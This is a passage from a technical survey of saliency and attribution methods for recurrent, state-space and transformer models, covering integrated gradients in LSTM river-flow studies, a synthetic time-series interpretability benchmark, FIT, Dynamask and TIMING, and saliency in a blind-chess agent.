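This is consistent with a gradient that fades within a few words, because a hundred distant words can matter together even if each has a tiny effect. Khandelwal and colleagues found that shuffling the words more than 50 positions back made no difference, but replacing them with random text did, so the LSTM seems to have retained the general topic. A per-word saliency map would show almost nothing for those words, and masking them one at a time might also miss their combined effect.

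### State-space models and transformers

State-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, are a newer kind of recurrent model. At each step, they multiply the stored state by numbers between 0 and 1. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025) proved that saliency in a state-space layer falls exponentially with distance. They also measured this decline in Mamba models of several sizes, before and during training.

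Another experiment tested whether the models used early inputs. Mamba classified small images, read as a sequence of 1,024 pixels, with 67.4% accuracy. Noise in the first 32 pixels lowered this to 65.8%, but noise in the last 32 lowered it to 12.6%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. The same noise in the first 32 pixels reduced a transformer's accuracy from 58.0% to 44.7%, which suggests that the top edge of the image contains useful information. Mamba's faded gradient for early inputs is therefore consistent with how little it uses them.

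An experiment by Wang and colleagues supports this reading. They fixed one of the multipliers at 1, so that part of the state never faded, and a two-layer Mamba's accuracy rose from 36% to 56% on a task that required looking up one of 256 stored pairs. *Sessa* (2026) combines attention with recurrence so that a token's influence can fall as a power of the distance, which is much slower than exponential decay over long texts.

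In a transformer, the number of steps between two tokens does not determine the number of factors in the gradient. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) measured the gradient norm at each position in ten language models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They differentiated the probability of the predicted token and averaged over 1,000 texts of 256 tokens. The resulting curves were often U-shaped, highest at the beginning and end. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) offers an explanation: residual connections carry the last token's gradient straight to the output, and the earliest tokens have many paths through successive attention layers, while middle tokens have neither advantage.

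Herasimchyk and colleagues checked the gradient curves by setting one embedding at a time to zero and measuring the change in the predicted token's logit. The resulting curves differed from the gradient curves by 0.06 on average, on a scale where 1 would mean moving all the influence from one end of the text to the other. So gradients show fairly accurately which positions these models use on average, but an average over 1,000 texts can hide a single text in which a word in the middle decides the prediction.

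## Integrated gradients in a model of river flow

In one recurrence in the previous section, the first input permanently determined the output, but its gradient almost vanished because tanh had flattened out, which is called saturation. A single tanh shows how much the gradient can understate an input's effect. For $y = \tanh(x)$ at $x = 4$, the gradient is 0.0013 and gradient times input is 0.005, yet moving $x$ from 0 to 4 raises $y$ by 0.999.

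### Averaging the gradient along a path

The method of integrated gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, takes the gradient at every point between a reference input $x'$ and the actual input $x$. The score of input $i$ is the average gradient along this straight line, multiplied by the distance the input has moved:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

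Here $F$ is the model's output, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the actual input. For the tanh example with a reference of zero, this gives

$$4\int_0^1 \big(1 - \tanh^2(4\alpha)\big)\,d\alpha = \tanh(4) - \tanh(0) = 0.999,$$

which is exactly the rise that the gradient at 4 missed.

With several inputs, the scores add up to the change in the output. To prove this, let $\varphi(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the output along the path. By the chain rule,

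$$\varphi'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}.$$

Integrating the right side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the scores, and integrating the left side gives $\varphi(1) - \varphi(0)$, so

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i = F(x) - F(x').$$

In the two-input model of the "though" sentence, the first clause now scores −1.99 and the second 1, and the two scores add up to the output, −0.99. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) uses the same proof to divide the difference between two runs of a forecast among the inputs that changed, with the first run as the reference.

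The sum property fixes the total score but not how it is divided among the inputs. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, with a reference of zero, integrated gradients gives $x_1$ the whole score of 1 and $x_2$ nothing, because $x_1$ is the smaller input all along the path. Another method changes the inputs from their reference values to their actual values one at a time and averages over both orders, which gives each input a half. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* acknowledges that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". Its formal case for the straight path rested partly on claims of uniqueness. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later work found counterexamples to these claims, and they prove uniqueness under other sets of conditions.

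### How many steps

A computer approximates the integral by averaging the gradient over a limited number of points. The usual formula divides the path into equal intervals and takes the gradient at the far end of each. For the tanh example, taking the gradient at the midpoint works much better.

| Number of gradients | Score, far ends | Score, middles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.283 |
| 4 | 0.502 | 0.997 |
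| 20 | 0.899 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.999 |

If the method uses only one gradient, taken at the input itself, it is just gradient times input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* reports that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum of the scores within 5% of the change in output, but it uses 100 to 1,000 for an LSTM that translates text. It advises users to compare the two values and add steps if they are not close.

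This check is especially important for recurrent networks. If the recurrence with the lasting first input runs for 50 steps, the exact score of that input is 0.995. But the output makes its whole jump when the first input is barely above zero, before the first of 1,000 evenly spaced points, so all 1,000 gradients and the computed score are almost zero. The only sign of the error is that the sum of the scores is 0.995 too low.

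### A year of weather for one day of discharge

Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues (2019), in *NeuralHydrology*, used integrated gradients to find out how far back in time the weather affected LSTMs' predictions of river flow. Each network had one layer of 10 hidden units and predicted a river's discharge on one day from 365 days of data on rain and snowfall, solar radiation, minimum and maximum temperature, and vapour pressure.

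They trained separate networks for two American river basins. The Clearwater basin covers 3,357 km², and 56% of its precipitation falls at temperatures below freezing. The Little River basin covers 105 km² and has no snow. On about 13 years of test data, the networks scored 0.76 and 0.72 on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always predicting the average discharge.

The reference input was a sequence of zeros. Kratzert and colleagues had standardised every variable, so zero meant that variable's average over the training period. The reference therefore represented a year without seasons, in which the same moderate amount of rain fell every day.

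### From 1,825 numbers to a count of days

Five variables over 365 days give 1,825 scores for each predicted day. Kratzert and colleagues first added up the five scores for each day. The sum property justifies this because each total is that day's share of the change in predicted discharge, but positive and negative scores on the same day can cancel.

They then searched the 365 totals, starting from the oldest day, for the first day-to-day change greater than 0.002. The days from that change to the prediction were the "time steps of influence". They chose the threshold by trial to exclude noise. Because they had also standardised discharge, the threshold equals 0.2% of a standard deviation of daily discharge.

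With a fixed threshold, the measured length of the network's memory depends partly on the size of the scores. Suppose the daily totals shrink by 5% with each day further back. If the most recent total is 1, the changes from one day to the next exceed 0.002 for about 63 days. If it is 0.1, they exceed it for only about 18 days, although the influence fades at the same rate. This could explain some of the difference between wet and dry seasons. A threshold set as a percentage of the day's largest score would avoid the problem.

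### Snow and rain

In the snowy Clearwater basin, the count stayed below 10 to 20 days from mid-July to late October. It rose through the winter and levelled off at 140 to 150 days from about 10 April to early June, then fell sharply. In the Little River basin, it was 10 to 15 days in summer, rose during the wet season to a median of about 120 days, and then declined more gradually.

Kratzert and colleagues attribute the pattern to how the two basins store water. In the basin with snow, summer discharge depends on recent showers, and much of the water evaporates. Winter snow stays on the ground for months, so spring discharge depends on snowfall since the autumn. In the basin without snow, the count grows as the wet season goes on because the discharge reflects more and more of the accumulated rain.

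In the Clearwater basin, the count began to rise while discharge was still low, which is good evidence that it is not just a measure of discharge. The plateau fits the explanation less well. In early April, 145 days reach back to mid-November, close to the start of the snow season, but by early June they reach back only to mid-January. If the network still used the entire winter, as Kratzert and colleagues conclude, the count should have grown to about 225 days. Perhaps the earliest snow had already melted by then, or its scores had fallen below the threshold.

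Kratzert and colleagues also correlated the networks' memory cells with the snow, soil moisture and groundwater simulated by a conventional river model, since the dataset had no measurements of these. Several cells had correlations above 0.5, including some in the Clearwater network that correlated with snow. But almost anything with a yearly cycle will correlate with snow. The cells were also more strongly correlated with groundwater in the Little River basin, where groundwater supplies a smaller share of the discharge, and the researchers say they cannot explain this.

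They therefore computed integrated gradients for the cell that best matched the snow, using its value on the last day as the output. Precipitation had positive scores and solar radiation negative ones, and the weather mattered only when temperatures were around or below freezing. This pattern is more specific than a shared yearly cycle, though it comes from a single example. They suggest that the negative scores reflect snow turning directly into vapour in the sun. The cell could also have learned that snow seldom falls on sunny days.

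### A thousand gradients per day

Integrated gradients, at 1,000 gradients per predicted day, requires 365,000 gradients to explain a year of daily predictions, compared with 365 for plain gradients. Kratzert and colleagues explained every day of the test period, which comes to about 4.7 million gradients per basin.

Each point on the path is a different input, so each backward pass needs its own forward run, unlike in the autocomplete network. If computing an output and its gradient takes as much computation as three forward runs, explaining one day with 1,000 steps takes as much as 3,000 forward runs. Perturbation would take only 1,826 forward runs if it replaced each of the 1,825 values with its average, one at a time, or 366 if it replaced whole days. At 1,000 steps, the gradient method loses its usual speed advantage over perturbation, although the perturbation scores would not add up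 to the change in discharge.

The computation is not a serious obstacle for 10 hidden units, and a computer can process many points at once, but it matters more in large studies. Jiang, Bevacqua and Zscheischler (2022), in *River flooding mechanisms and their changes in Europe*, trained ten LSTMs for each of 1,077 catchments and applied integrated gradients to the largest discharge of each year. There were 53,968 such floods, so using ten networks for each gives about 540,000 explanations.

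Jiang and colleagues also had to condense the results, because each explanation had 540 scores, one for each day's precipitation, temperature and day length over 180 days. They averaged the scores over the ten networks, added them up separately for the last seven days and the earlier period, and grouped floods with similar totals. The groups corresponded to recent rain, earlier rain that had soaked the soil, and snowmelt. Over 70 years, snowmelt floods became rarer and floods from recent rain more common, as one would expect in a warming climate.

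The division at seven days assumes that the networks weigh old and new rain without bias. Xu, Lin and colleagues warn in *Uncovering the Dynamic Drivers of Floods Through Interpretable Deep Learning* that the gradient problems of recurrent networks tend to make recent inputs look important, and they used a type of transformer instead. A river network may never have learned to use early rain, like the LSTM in the previous section that missed the early block. Its low scores for that rain would then be weak evidence about what caused the flood.

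### Compared with what?

As in the first section, standardising the inputs changes the scores because a baseline of zero then means average rainfall. If each millimetre of rain adds 0.3 to the discharge and the average is 4 mm a day, a day with 4 mm scores zero and a dry day scores −1.2. With no rain as the baseline, the same days would score 1.2 and zero.

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) found a similar effect in the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that produce chaotic motion. All three variables received low importance scores near the centre of the motion when the reference was the average state. The paper argues that choosing an explicit reference can be an advantage because it makes the question explicit, but that a "null" state is ambiguous for a system that changes over time. It suggests using the average for each day of the year, another forecast or another member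 of an ensemble as the reference. A daily average would have kept the seasons in the reference for the Clearwater basin, so the scores would have explained why this spring differed from a normal one.

Recent weather models use different references. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) uses the climatological mean of each input field. *RainPro-8* (2025), which predicts rain up to eight hours ahead, uses each variable's minimum because this brings the predicted probability of rain close to zero. Using minimums would be riskier for a river model, because the training data for these basins include no year without rain.

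*Interpretable Machine Learning for Traffic Congestion Prediction* (2026) tried three references on a bidirectional LSTM and found that the sizes of the scores varied, while the most important features and the directions of their effects remained stable. This is some reassurance for anyone who only wants a ranking, but it doesn't help with the count of days, which depends on whether a change exceeds 0.002.

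### A year in which it always rains

Halfway between the reference and a real year, each day has half its actual rain plus half the average, so a dry day gets 2 mm if the average is 4 mm. At every point on the path except the last, it rains on all 365 days, and seasonal variation grows from zero to its actual size along the way. The network never trained on such weather, so its gradients there may be arbitrary. The sum check can't detect this because the scores add up anyway.

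Even real records cover few of the possible combinations of weather. *HydroTuring* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether river models obey conservation laws, gives the example of a 14,610-day record with each variable divided into ten ranges. Five variables then have 100,000 possible combinations, and the record can include at most 15% of them.

Perturbation methods have the same weakness, as the film reviews with erased words showed. Expected gradients, a variant of integrated gradients, partly fixes it by averaging the scores over many references drawn from the data. Both ends of each path are then real weather, though the points between them are still blends. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) for scaling* (2025) applied this variant to water movement in a watershed.

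### Two kinds of agreement

Kratzert and colleagues' main evidence for the method is that its scores match what hydrologists know. This supports the method only if the network itself responds to weather as a real river does, which a good fit does not guarantee. In *Interrogating the Functional Realism of Deep Learning Rainfall–Runoff Models*, Bayati, Ameli and Razavi (2026) measured how an LSTM responded to isolated changes in the weather in 672 North American catchments where it predicted well. In over 70% of the rain-dominated catchments, a short rise in temperature went with a rise in simulated flow even when no rain fell. In snowy catchments, the LSTM often used potential evaporation as a stand-in for snowmelt.

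A faithful explanation of that LSTM should expose these shortcuts, so an explanation that showed only sensible hydrology would be less credible. More generally, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* reports finding no empirical test that could distinguish a fault in the model from a fault in the attribution method. EGU's *what machine learning can and cannot tell us about floods* (2026) adds that an important feature may only be a proxy for something nobody measured.

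Kirchner (2026), in *Assessing behavior and performance of deep learning models*, proposes extracting the response to rainfall from both the model and the real river, and comparing the two. This would test whether the network behaves like the river, but we would still need to test whether the scores reflect what the network does. *GNN-VIEW* tests scores in this way for Earth-system models by deleting inputs in order of their scores and comparing the effect with that of deleting them at random or in order of size. The comparison with size is a useful control because integrated gradients multiply the average gradient by the input's distance from the reference, and can rank large inputs highly for that reason alone.

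The count of days would be easy to test in the same way. Replacing all the Clearwater weather more than 20 days old with seasonal averages should hardly change the predicted discharge in August, but should change it a good deal in April. Each test needs one extra forward run per predicted day.

The counts of 15 days in August and 145 in April support Kratzert and colleagues, because a method that always highlighted the most recent inputs could not have produced them. Ley, Bormann and Casper provide further support in *Exploring different explainable artificial intelligence algorithms applied to a LSTM*, which studies the Ems, a lowland river in Germany. They compared six methods, including plain saliency, gradient times input, integrated gradients and two perturbation methods. All six gave a similar yearly pattern, with short influence in the wet spring and longer influence in the dry summer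 and autumn. The number of days varied between methods, so Kratzert and colleagues' figure of 145 days is much less certain than their finding that influence lasts longer in spring than in summer. One plain gradient per day would have been enough to show the seasonal pattern on the Ems.

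## A benchmark of saliency on synthetic time series

Nobody knows which days of weather a flood-prediction network uses, so the flood studies could only compare their saliency scores with hydrological knowledge. Ismail and colleagues avoided this problem in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, published a year after their work on input-cell attention. They generated time series and chose where to put the informative values. Most saliency methods found the right time steps but could not distinguish the informative features from the noise within those steps.

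### Seventy datasets with planted signals

Each example was a grid of 50 features by 50 time steps, or 2,500 cells. Ismail and colleagues filled each grid with noise from one of seven random processes, such as independent Gaussian noise, autoregressive series (in which each value depends on earlier ones) and noisy sine waves. As in their earlier block experiments, they marked the class by adding 1 to, or subtracting 1 from, every cell in a chosen region.

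The benchmark has 70 datasets, built from ten choices of informative region. In Middle Box, the region is a rectangle in the centre of the grid, and in Moving Box the rectangle's position varies between examples. Both come in a large version, with more than 35% of the cells informative, and a small one, with less than 10%. The region in Rare Time covers most of the features over a few time steps, while in Rare Feature it covers a few features over most of the time steps. Both have fixed and moving versions. In the last two of the ten, the class is determined by the region's position rather than the sign of the added value.

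The networks were an LSTM, an LSTM with input-cell attention, a transformer and a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which slides filters along the time axis. The reported results cover only networks with accuracy above 95%. Six of the ten saliency methods use gradients, including the plain gradient, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. Three others replace or shuffle inputs, and Shapley value sampling adds the inputs back in random orders and averages the effect of each. As a control, Ismail and colleagues shuffled the scores of a randomly chosen method.

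The benchmark tested each method by masking the highest-scoring cells first, until the masked cells accounted for 10% of the total saliency, then 20%, and so on, and measuring the network's accuracy each time. It used shares of saliency instead of a fixed number of cells because saliency fell roughly exponentially with rank, so cells close together in the ranking could have very different scores. The replacement values came from the original noise process, to keep the masked examples similar to the training data. This is better than using zeros, although a rectangle with holes in it is still slightly unusual.

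At each level of masking, they computed a weighted precision and recall:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{saliency on masked informative cells}}{\text{saliency on all masked cells}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{saliency on masked informative cells}}{\text{saliency on all informative cells}}.$$

The weighting inflates recall. Suppose one of ten informative cells scores 1 and the other nine score 0.01 each. If only the first is masked, recall is 1/1.09, or 92%, although the method has found just one of the ten cells.

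### The right steps, the wrong features

The methods were much better at identifying informative time steps than informative features. A step counted as informative if any of its features was. For features, recall was very high but precision was very low. When a step had high saliency, nearly all its features did too, regardless of their values.

The choice of network affected precision and recall more than the choice of method did. For the LSTM, masking the highest-scoring cells did not clearly lower accuracy faster than masking with shuffled scores. Gradients fading over time may explain some of this, but the saliency scores also failed to distinguish features within a time step for the TCN and the transformer, which have no long chain of hidden states.

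In most cases, the methods with the steepest falls in accuracy had the lowest precision and recall in finding the planted cells. One reason may be that Ismail and colleagues masked a percentage of the total saliency. If a method gives every cell the same score, masking 50% of the saliency removes half the grid, but if a few cells have most of the saliency, masking 50% removes only those.

### The same grid as an image

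To test whether the time dimension caused the problem, Ismail and colleagues treated the grids as images and trained an ordinary image network on them. Its gradients were highest on cells that were informative along both the time and feature axes, while the TCN's gradients were high across whole time steps.

Ismail and colleagues also fed 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits to a TCN, arranging each image as 28 features over 28 steps, two features over 392 steps, or one feature over 784 steps. The saliency maps were easy to interpret with one feature and harder with two or 28. They conclude that saliency fails when a model's input has both a time axis and a feature axis. They do not recommend treating time series as images, which often lowers accuracy.

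The single-feature result is weaker evidence than it looks. A method that can only find time steps will produce a perfect map when each step has one feature, because there are no other features to tell apart. The comparison with the image network is more informative, but it changes both the network and the treatment of the data. Ismail and colleagues call the exact mathematical mechanism "an open question", and several reviewers of their paper criticised the lack of theory.

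### A correct gradient that fails the test

The first layer may be part of the explanation. A TCN, an LSTM and a transformer usually begin by mixing all the features of a time step, while an image network's filters cover only a few neighbouring rows. A very simple model of this kind adds up the 50 features at each step and cubes the total:

$$z_t = \sum_i x_{i,t}, \qquad S = \sum_t z_t^3, \qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{i,t}} = 3z_t^2.$$

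Suppose the box covers 30 features and 30 steps, with Gaussian noise everywhere. For a positive example, $z_t$ is about 30 inside the box's time window and varies around zero outside it, with a standard deviation of about 7. The sign of $S$ therefore gives the right class almost every time. The gradient is about 2,700 inside the window and typically about 150 outside it, but at each step it is the same for all 50 features.

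This model reproduces the benchmark's main finding. Its gradients correctly show that a small change in a noise feature would change $S$ by as much as the same change in an informative one. The planted cells mark where the class information is, but a network can classify perfectly while also responding to cells that carry none. Training does little to remove that response because the noise hardly ever causes an error.

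An even simpler model adds up all 2,500 cells. With 100 informative cells, the sum averages 100 for positive examples and has a standard deviation of 50, so its sign is right about 98% of the time. The model passes the 95% accuracy requirement, yet its saliency map is flat. A map with near-random precision may therefore describe such a network accurately. Ismail and colleagues recognised that models may not need every informative cell, which is one reason they also measured accuracy under masking. But their precision metric still counts saliency on a noise cell as an error, even if the network responds to that cell.

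### Temporal saliency rescaling

Ismail and colleagues proposed a remedy that works on top of any saliency method. Temporal saliency rescaling first looks for important steps, then for important features within them:

1. Compute the saliency map $R$ of the original input.
2. Set all the features at one time step to zero, compute the map again, and add up the absolute changes over all cells. This is the step's time score. Repeat for every step.
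3. For each step whose time score exceeds a threshold, mask one feature at a time and add up the changes in the map in the same way. These are the feature scores.
4. Multiply the time score by the feature score to get the score of each cell.

The table shows the published results for the TCN. The first number is the area under the precision-recall curve (higher is better), and the second is the area under the accuracy curve during masking (lower is better).

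| Method | Middle Box | Moving Box |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.331, 64.90 | 0.225, 95.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.294, 64.00 | 0.241, 92.90 |
| Deep SHAP | 0.344, 68.30 | 0.288, 94.05 |
| Rescaled gradient | 0.399, 62.20 | 0.335, 84.00 |

Deep SHAP compares the network's internal activity with its activity for a set of reference inputs. Rescaling the plain gradient beat all three alternatives, by a larger margin on Moving Box. Rescaling didn't help SmoothGrad, perhaps because the noise SmoothGrad adds changes the map from one run to the next.

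The table has no random baseline, which makes the gains hard to judge. In the large boxes, more than 35% of the cells are informative, so cells chosen at random would have a precision above 0.35. If the Middle Box figures come from the large version and the area covers the full range of masking, the plain gradient did no better than chance, and rescaling did only slightly better.

Rescaling is also unusual in that it masks inputs but records changes in the saliency map rather than in the output. In a linear model the gradient is the same for every input, so masking doesn't change it and every rescaled gradient is zero, however much the inputs contribute. Rescaling does help in the cubic model, where setting one cell to zero changes $z_t$ by the cell's value and so changes the gradient. The absolute value of a cell averages about 1.17 inside the box and 0.80 outside it, so informative cells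 tend to get higher feature scores. Rescaling thus brings in the input's value, which the plain gradient leaves out and gradient times input would have included with almost no extra computation.

### From 100 to 2,550 masked runs

The third step of the published algorithm is ambiguous. In the text, it masks a feature at one time step, but in the formula, it sets the feature to zero at every step. The supplement by Ismail and colleagues has the version that masks a single cell, and it gives the approximate number of saliency maps each variant needs for $T$ time steps and $N$ features.

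| Version | Maps needed | With 50 features and 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One cell at a time | $T + T(1-\alpha)N$ | 2,550 if no step is skipped, 300 if 90% are |
| Groups of $G$ features | $T + T(1-\alpha)N/G$ | 300 with groups of 10 and no step skipped |
| Whole steps, then whole features | $T + N$ | 100 |

In these formulas, $\alpha$ is the share of steps skipped, although the algorithm compares $\alpha$ directly with the time scores. Masking a feature over all time gives the same result for every step, so the method needs only 50 runs for the features and 50 for the steps. The repository *TS Interpretability Benchmark*, by Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, lists rescaling with the handwritten-digit experiments, not with the main benchmark. Anyone who reruns the method should check which masking the code uses.

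The version that needs less computation is also less expressive, because it gives each feature a single score and so ranks the features the same way at every step. If feature $a$ matters only at step 1 and feature $b$ only at step 2, both features and both steps may get equal scores, making all four products equal. This version suits the benchmark because the benchmark's boxes are rectangles, but it would do worse on a patient whose heart rate matters in the morning and whose blood pressure matters at night.

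The full version of rescaling loses the speed advantage of gradients. If one gradient takes as much computation as three forward runs, 2,550 plain gradients take as much as 7,650 forward runs. Replacing each of the 2,500 cells once would take about 2,500 forward runs. With integrated gradients at 50 points each, rescaling would need 127,500 gradients for one example.

One reviewer said the method required too much computation, and another asked whether simply masking each cell would work as well. The researchers acknowledged the first limitation and said that the threshold controls the amount of computation. They also compared plain gradients, masking and rescaled gradients on three networks and two datasets. Rescaling the gradients beat masking in all six cases and plain gradients in five. The exception was the TCN on Rare Time, where rescaling lowered the area under the precision-recall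 curve from 0.334 to 0.103. For the TCN on Middle Box, rescaling raised it from 0.237 to 0.541, a much larger gain than in the published table, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Another reviewer objected that most of the data were really images with one axis relabeled as time. The researchers responded with a new dataset in which the informative and uninformative features followed different random processes and the class depended on the sum of the informative values. They found the same pattern. *WinTSR* (2024), a windowed version of rescaling, tests the idea on three real datasets and several recent networks, including a large pretrained one, and reports consistent improvements over other methods.

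### Scoring the change in a prediction

Other researchers built methods for time series from the start. Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, proposed FIT, which explains models that make a prediction at every step. It asks how much of the latest change in the prediction one new observation can account for. If $p_t$ is the predicted distribution with all the data up to step $t$, and $p_{t,i}$ is the prediction when only feature $i$ is known at step $t$, the score is

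$$I_{i,t} = \text{KL}(p_t \,\|\, p_{t-1}) - \text{KL}(p_t \,\|\, p_{t,i}).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. Suppose a patient's predicted risk of death rises from 0.2 to 0.6, and knowing only the new blood pressure would have raised it to 0.5. The divergence of the 0.6 prediction is 0.38 from the 0.2 prediction and 0.02 from the 0.5 prediction, so blood pressure scores the difference, 0.36. A reading that would have left the risk at 0.2 scores zero.

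To compute $p_{t,i}$, FIT trains a second model to generate plausible values for the features it treats as unknown, given the past and the known feature. It then averages the predictions over many samples. This avoids the unlikely inputs that zeros can create, but the scores depend on how good the second model is.

Tonekaboni and colleagues tested FIT on artificial data with two hidden states, each with its own deciding feature. FIT had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.171, compared with 0.041 for integrated gradients and 0.038 for DeepLIFT, the method on which Deep SHAP is based. But the test used a definition of importance close to FIT's own, counting an observation as important only when the state changed. Gradient methods often found the right feature but kept marking it while the state lasted, which counted as an error.

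Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, used nearly the same data but counted the deciding feature as important at every step, since the label at each step depends on it. Integrated gradients reached 0.79, while FIT and all the other older methods scored 0.70 or less. Part of the rise in scores was automatic, because a third of the inputs now counted as important and random scores would reach about 0.33. But the new definition of importance also reversed the ranking of integrated gradients and FIT.

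Crabbé and van der Schaar's own method, Dynamask, scored highest, at 0.85. It learns a mask that assigns each cell a number between 0 and 1. A cell with a value of 1 stays as it is, and a cell with a lower value moves toward the average of the same feature at nearby times. Training adjusts the mask so that the prediction changes as little as possible while only a chosen fraction of the cells keep their values. An optional penalty discourages abrupt changes in the mask over time. Each explanation requires its own small training run, with repeated backward passes. Dynamask marked 32% of the inputs as important, compared with 87% for integrated gradients.

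In a simpler test, Crabbé and van der Schaar used a function that adds up the squares of a few chosen inputs. Integrated gradients had almost perfect precision but a recall of only 0.14, compared with 0.58 to 0.68 for Dynamask. The low recall does not look like a real fault, because with a reference of zero, integrated gradients scores each input in this function at exactly its square, which is its true contribution. An input of 0.1 scores 0.01 and an input of 2 scores 4. Dynamask is designed to push its scores toward 0 or 1, which suits a test that only measures whether inputs are correctly identified as mattering or not.

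On hospital records, the better method depended on the task. When Tonekaboni and colleagues removed each patient's 50 highest-scoring observations from the input to a model predicting death, its AUROC, a measure of how well it ranks patients by risk, fell by 0.133 with FIT and 0.056 with integrated gradients. For a model predicting treatments, it fell by 0.050 with FIT and 0.068 with integrated gradients. They ran the mortality test on patients whose predicted risk had changed a lot, which is the situation they designed FIT for.

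### Effects that cancel

Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) argue in *TIMING* that such removal tests had underrated integrated gradients because they remove many observations at once, so effects in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose removing one observation lowers a probability from 0.5 to 0.2 and removing a second raises it back to 0.5. Removing both leaves the probability unchanged, so the pair appears less important than two weak observations whose removal lowers it by 0.05 each, or 0.1 in total.

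Their alternative removes observations one at a time, in order of absolute score, and adds up the size of each change in the predicted probability. The first pair then scores 0.6 and the second 0.1. The full measure adds the changes in all the class probabilities, which doubles both numbers when there are two classes. The table compares this cumulative measure with an older one for a GRU that predicts death from 48 hours of intensive care data.

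| Method | Predictions unchanged after removing 10% at once | Cumulative change over 50 removals |
|---|---|---|
| Extrmask | 93.0% | 0.204 |
| ContraLSP | 98.1% | 0.013 |
| TimeX++ | 99.1% | 0.027 |
| Integrated gradients, ranked by absolute value | 97.4% | 0.342 |
| Integrated gradients, ranked with signs | 85.5% | 0.248 |

Lower numbers are better in the first column, and higher numbers are better in the second. The two rows for integrated gradients use the same scores. Ranking these scores with their signs removes only observations that supported the prediction, so nothing cancels and the result on the older measure improves sharply. The older measure therefore treated signed scores unfairly, because its result depended on whether someone had taken absolute values first.

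The 2020 benchmark may have a related problem, because Ismail and colleagues do not mention absolute values in their ranking procedure. In negative examples, lowering the value of an informative cell makes the negative class more likely, so the gradient of that class's score with respect to the cell is negative. If they ranked signed gradients, the informative cells in those examples would have ranked last. Integrated gradients would usually have avoided this, since a negative gradient times a negative input is positive.

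In a wider comparison on the same hospital data, the methods built for time series did badly on the cumulative measure. Dynamask scored 0.052, FIT 0.015 and WinIT 0.020. WinIT extends FIT by accounting for dependencies between observations and combining importance over time. Integrated gradients scored 0.342 and Gradient SHAP, which averages over noisy inputs and several references, scored 0.327. The ranking held whether the removed observations were replaced with zeros or with averages. With 10% of observations removed, integrated gradients scored 0.549 against Extrmask's 0.305 using zeros, and 0.243 against 0.154 using averages.

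The cumulative measure also has a weakness, because alternating positive and negative effects can inflate it. If every removal lowers a probability, it soon approaches zero and later removals can hardly change it, whereas alternating effects keep the probability near the middle, where each removal has more effect. Jang and colleagues acknowledge this and say that methods should not use signs to manipulate the order.

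They also improved integrated gradients for time series. As in the river model, the usual path can pass through series unlike any in the training data. All values also grow together along it, so the relationships between time steps never change. TIMING keeps randomly chosen stretches of the series at their real values while the rest grow from zero. It draws new stretches at each point on the path, so it needs no extra gradients. Explaining the output for one patient took about 0.04 seconds. However, the scores no longer add up to the change in output.

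TIMING raised the cumulative score on the hospital data from 0.342 to 0.366, a small gain given that each figure has a standard error of 0.021. The score more than doubled on data from simulated boiler faults, from 0.752 to 1.578, and rose by 1% to 35% on four other datasets.

On synthetic data, different methods did best at finding the planted signal and at finding what the model responds to. In a dataset where the deciding feature switches over time, ContraLSP scored 0.851 on recall of the planted cells, and integrated gradients scored 0.433. But removing the observations that ContraLSP ranked highest changed the predictions by 0.158, compared with 0.196 for integrated gradients. Jang and colleagues give more weight to the second test because a network may not use the cells that generated the labels, a problem that also affects the 2020 benchmark. Their results are a good reason to reconsider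 integrated gradients for time series, but they did not include the plain gradient among the 13 methods they compared with TIMING.

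## Grouping features in game-playing and control agents

An agent's network may take thousands of numbers as input at every step, when it chooses an action. That would give too many saliency scores to read one by one, so researchers combine them over groups of features, time steps and examples. Penumbra, a program that plays a variant of chess, is a useful case because its developer checked the combined scores by retraining the network without each group.

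### A chess program with 6,656 inputs

In reconnaissance blind chess, players cannot see the opponent's pieces. On each turn, a player first senses, which means looking at one 3-by-3 patch of the board, and then moves. *Deep Synoptic Monte Carlo Planning in Reconnaissance Blind Chess* (Clark, 2021) describes Penumbra, which won the official 2020 competition against 33 other programs.

Penumbra tracks every position the opponent's pieces could be in, samples up to 128 of them at random, and summarises these for its network in 104 planes. Each plane has a 0 or a 1 for each of the 64 squares. For example, one plane marks the squares where an opposing knight could be, and another marks those where one definitely is. The network has no recurrent memory, so earlier turns affect it only through this summary. The network's main output is a policy, which scores the possible actions.

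Clark averaged the absolute gradients of the policy over the squares of each plane, over batches of test examples and over the course of training. The table shows a few of the planes. The last column gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when Clark retrained the network without that plane.

| Plane | Rank | Saliency, all squares | Saliency, squares marked 1 | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
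| Stage (sense or move) | 1 | 3.14 | 3.45 | −0.19 |
| Opponent's last capture | 2 | 2.83 | 6.51 | −0.08 |
| Possibly safe opposing king | 3 | 2.06 | 3.38 | +0.07 |
| Not own piece | 9 | 1.43 | 1.13 | −0.29 |
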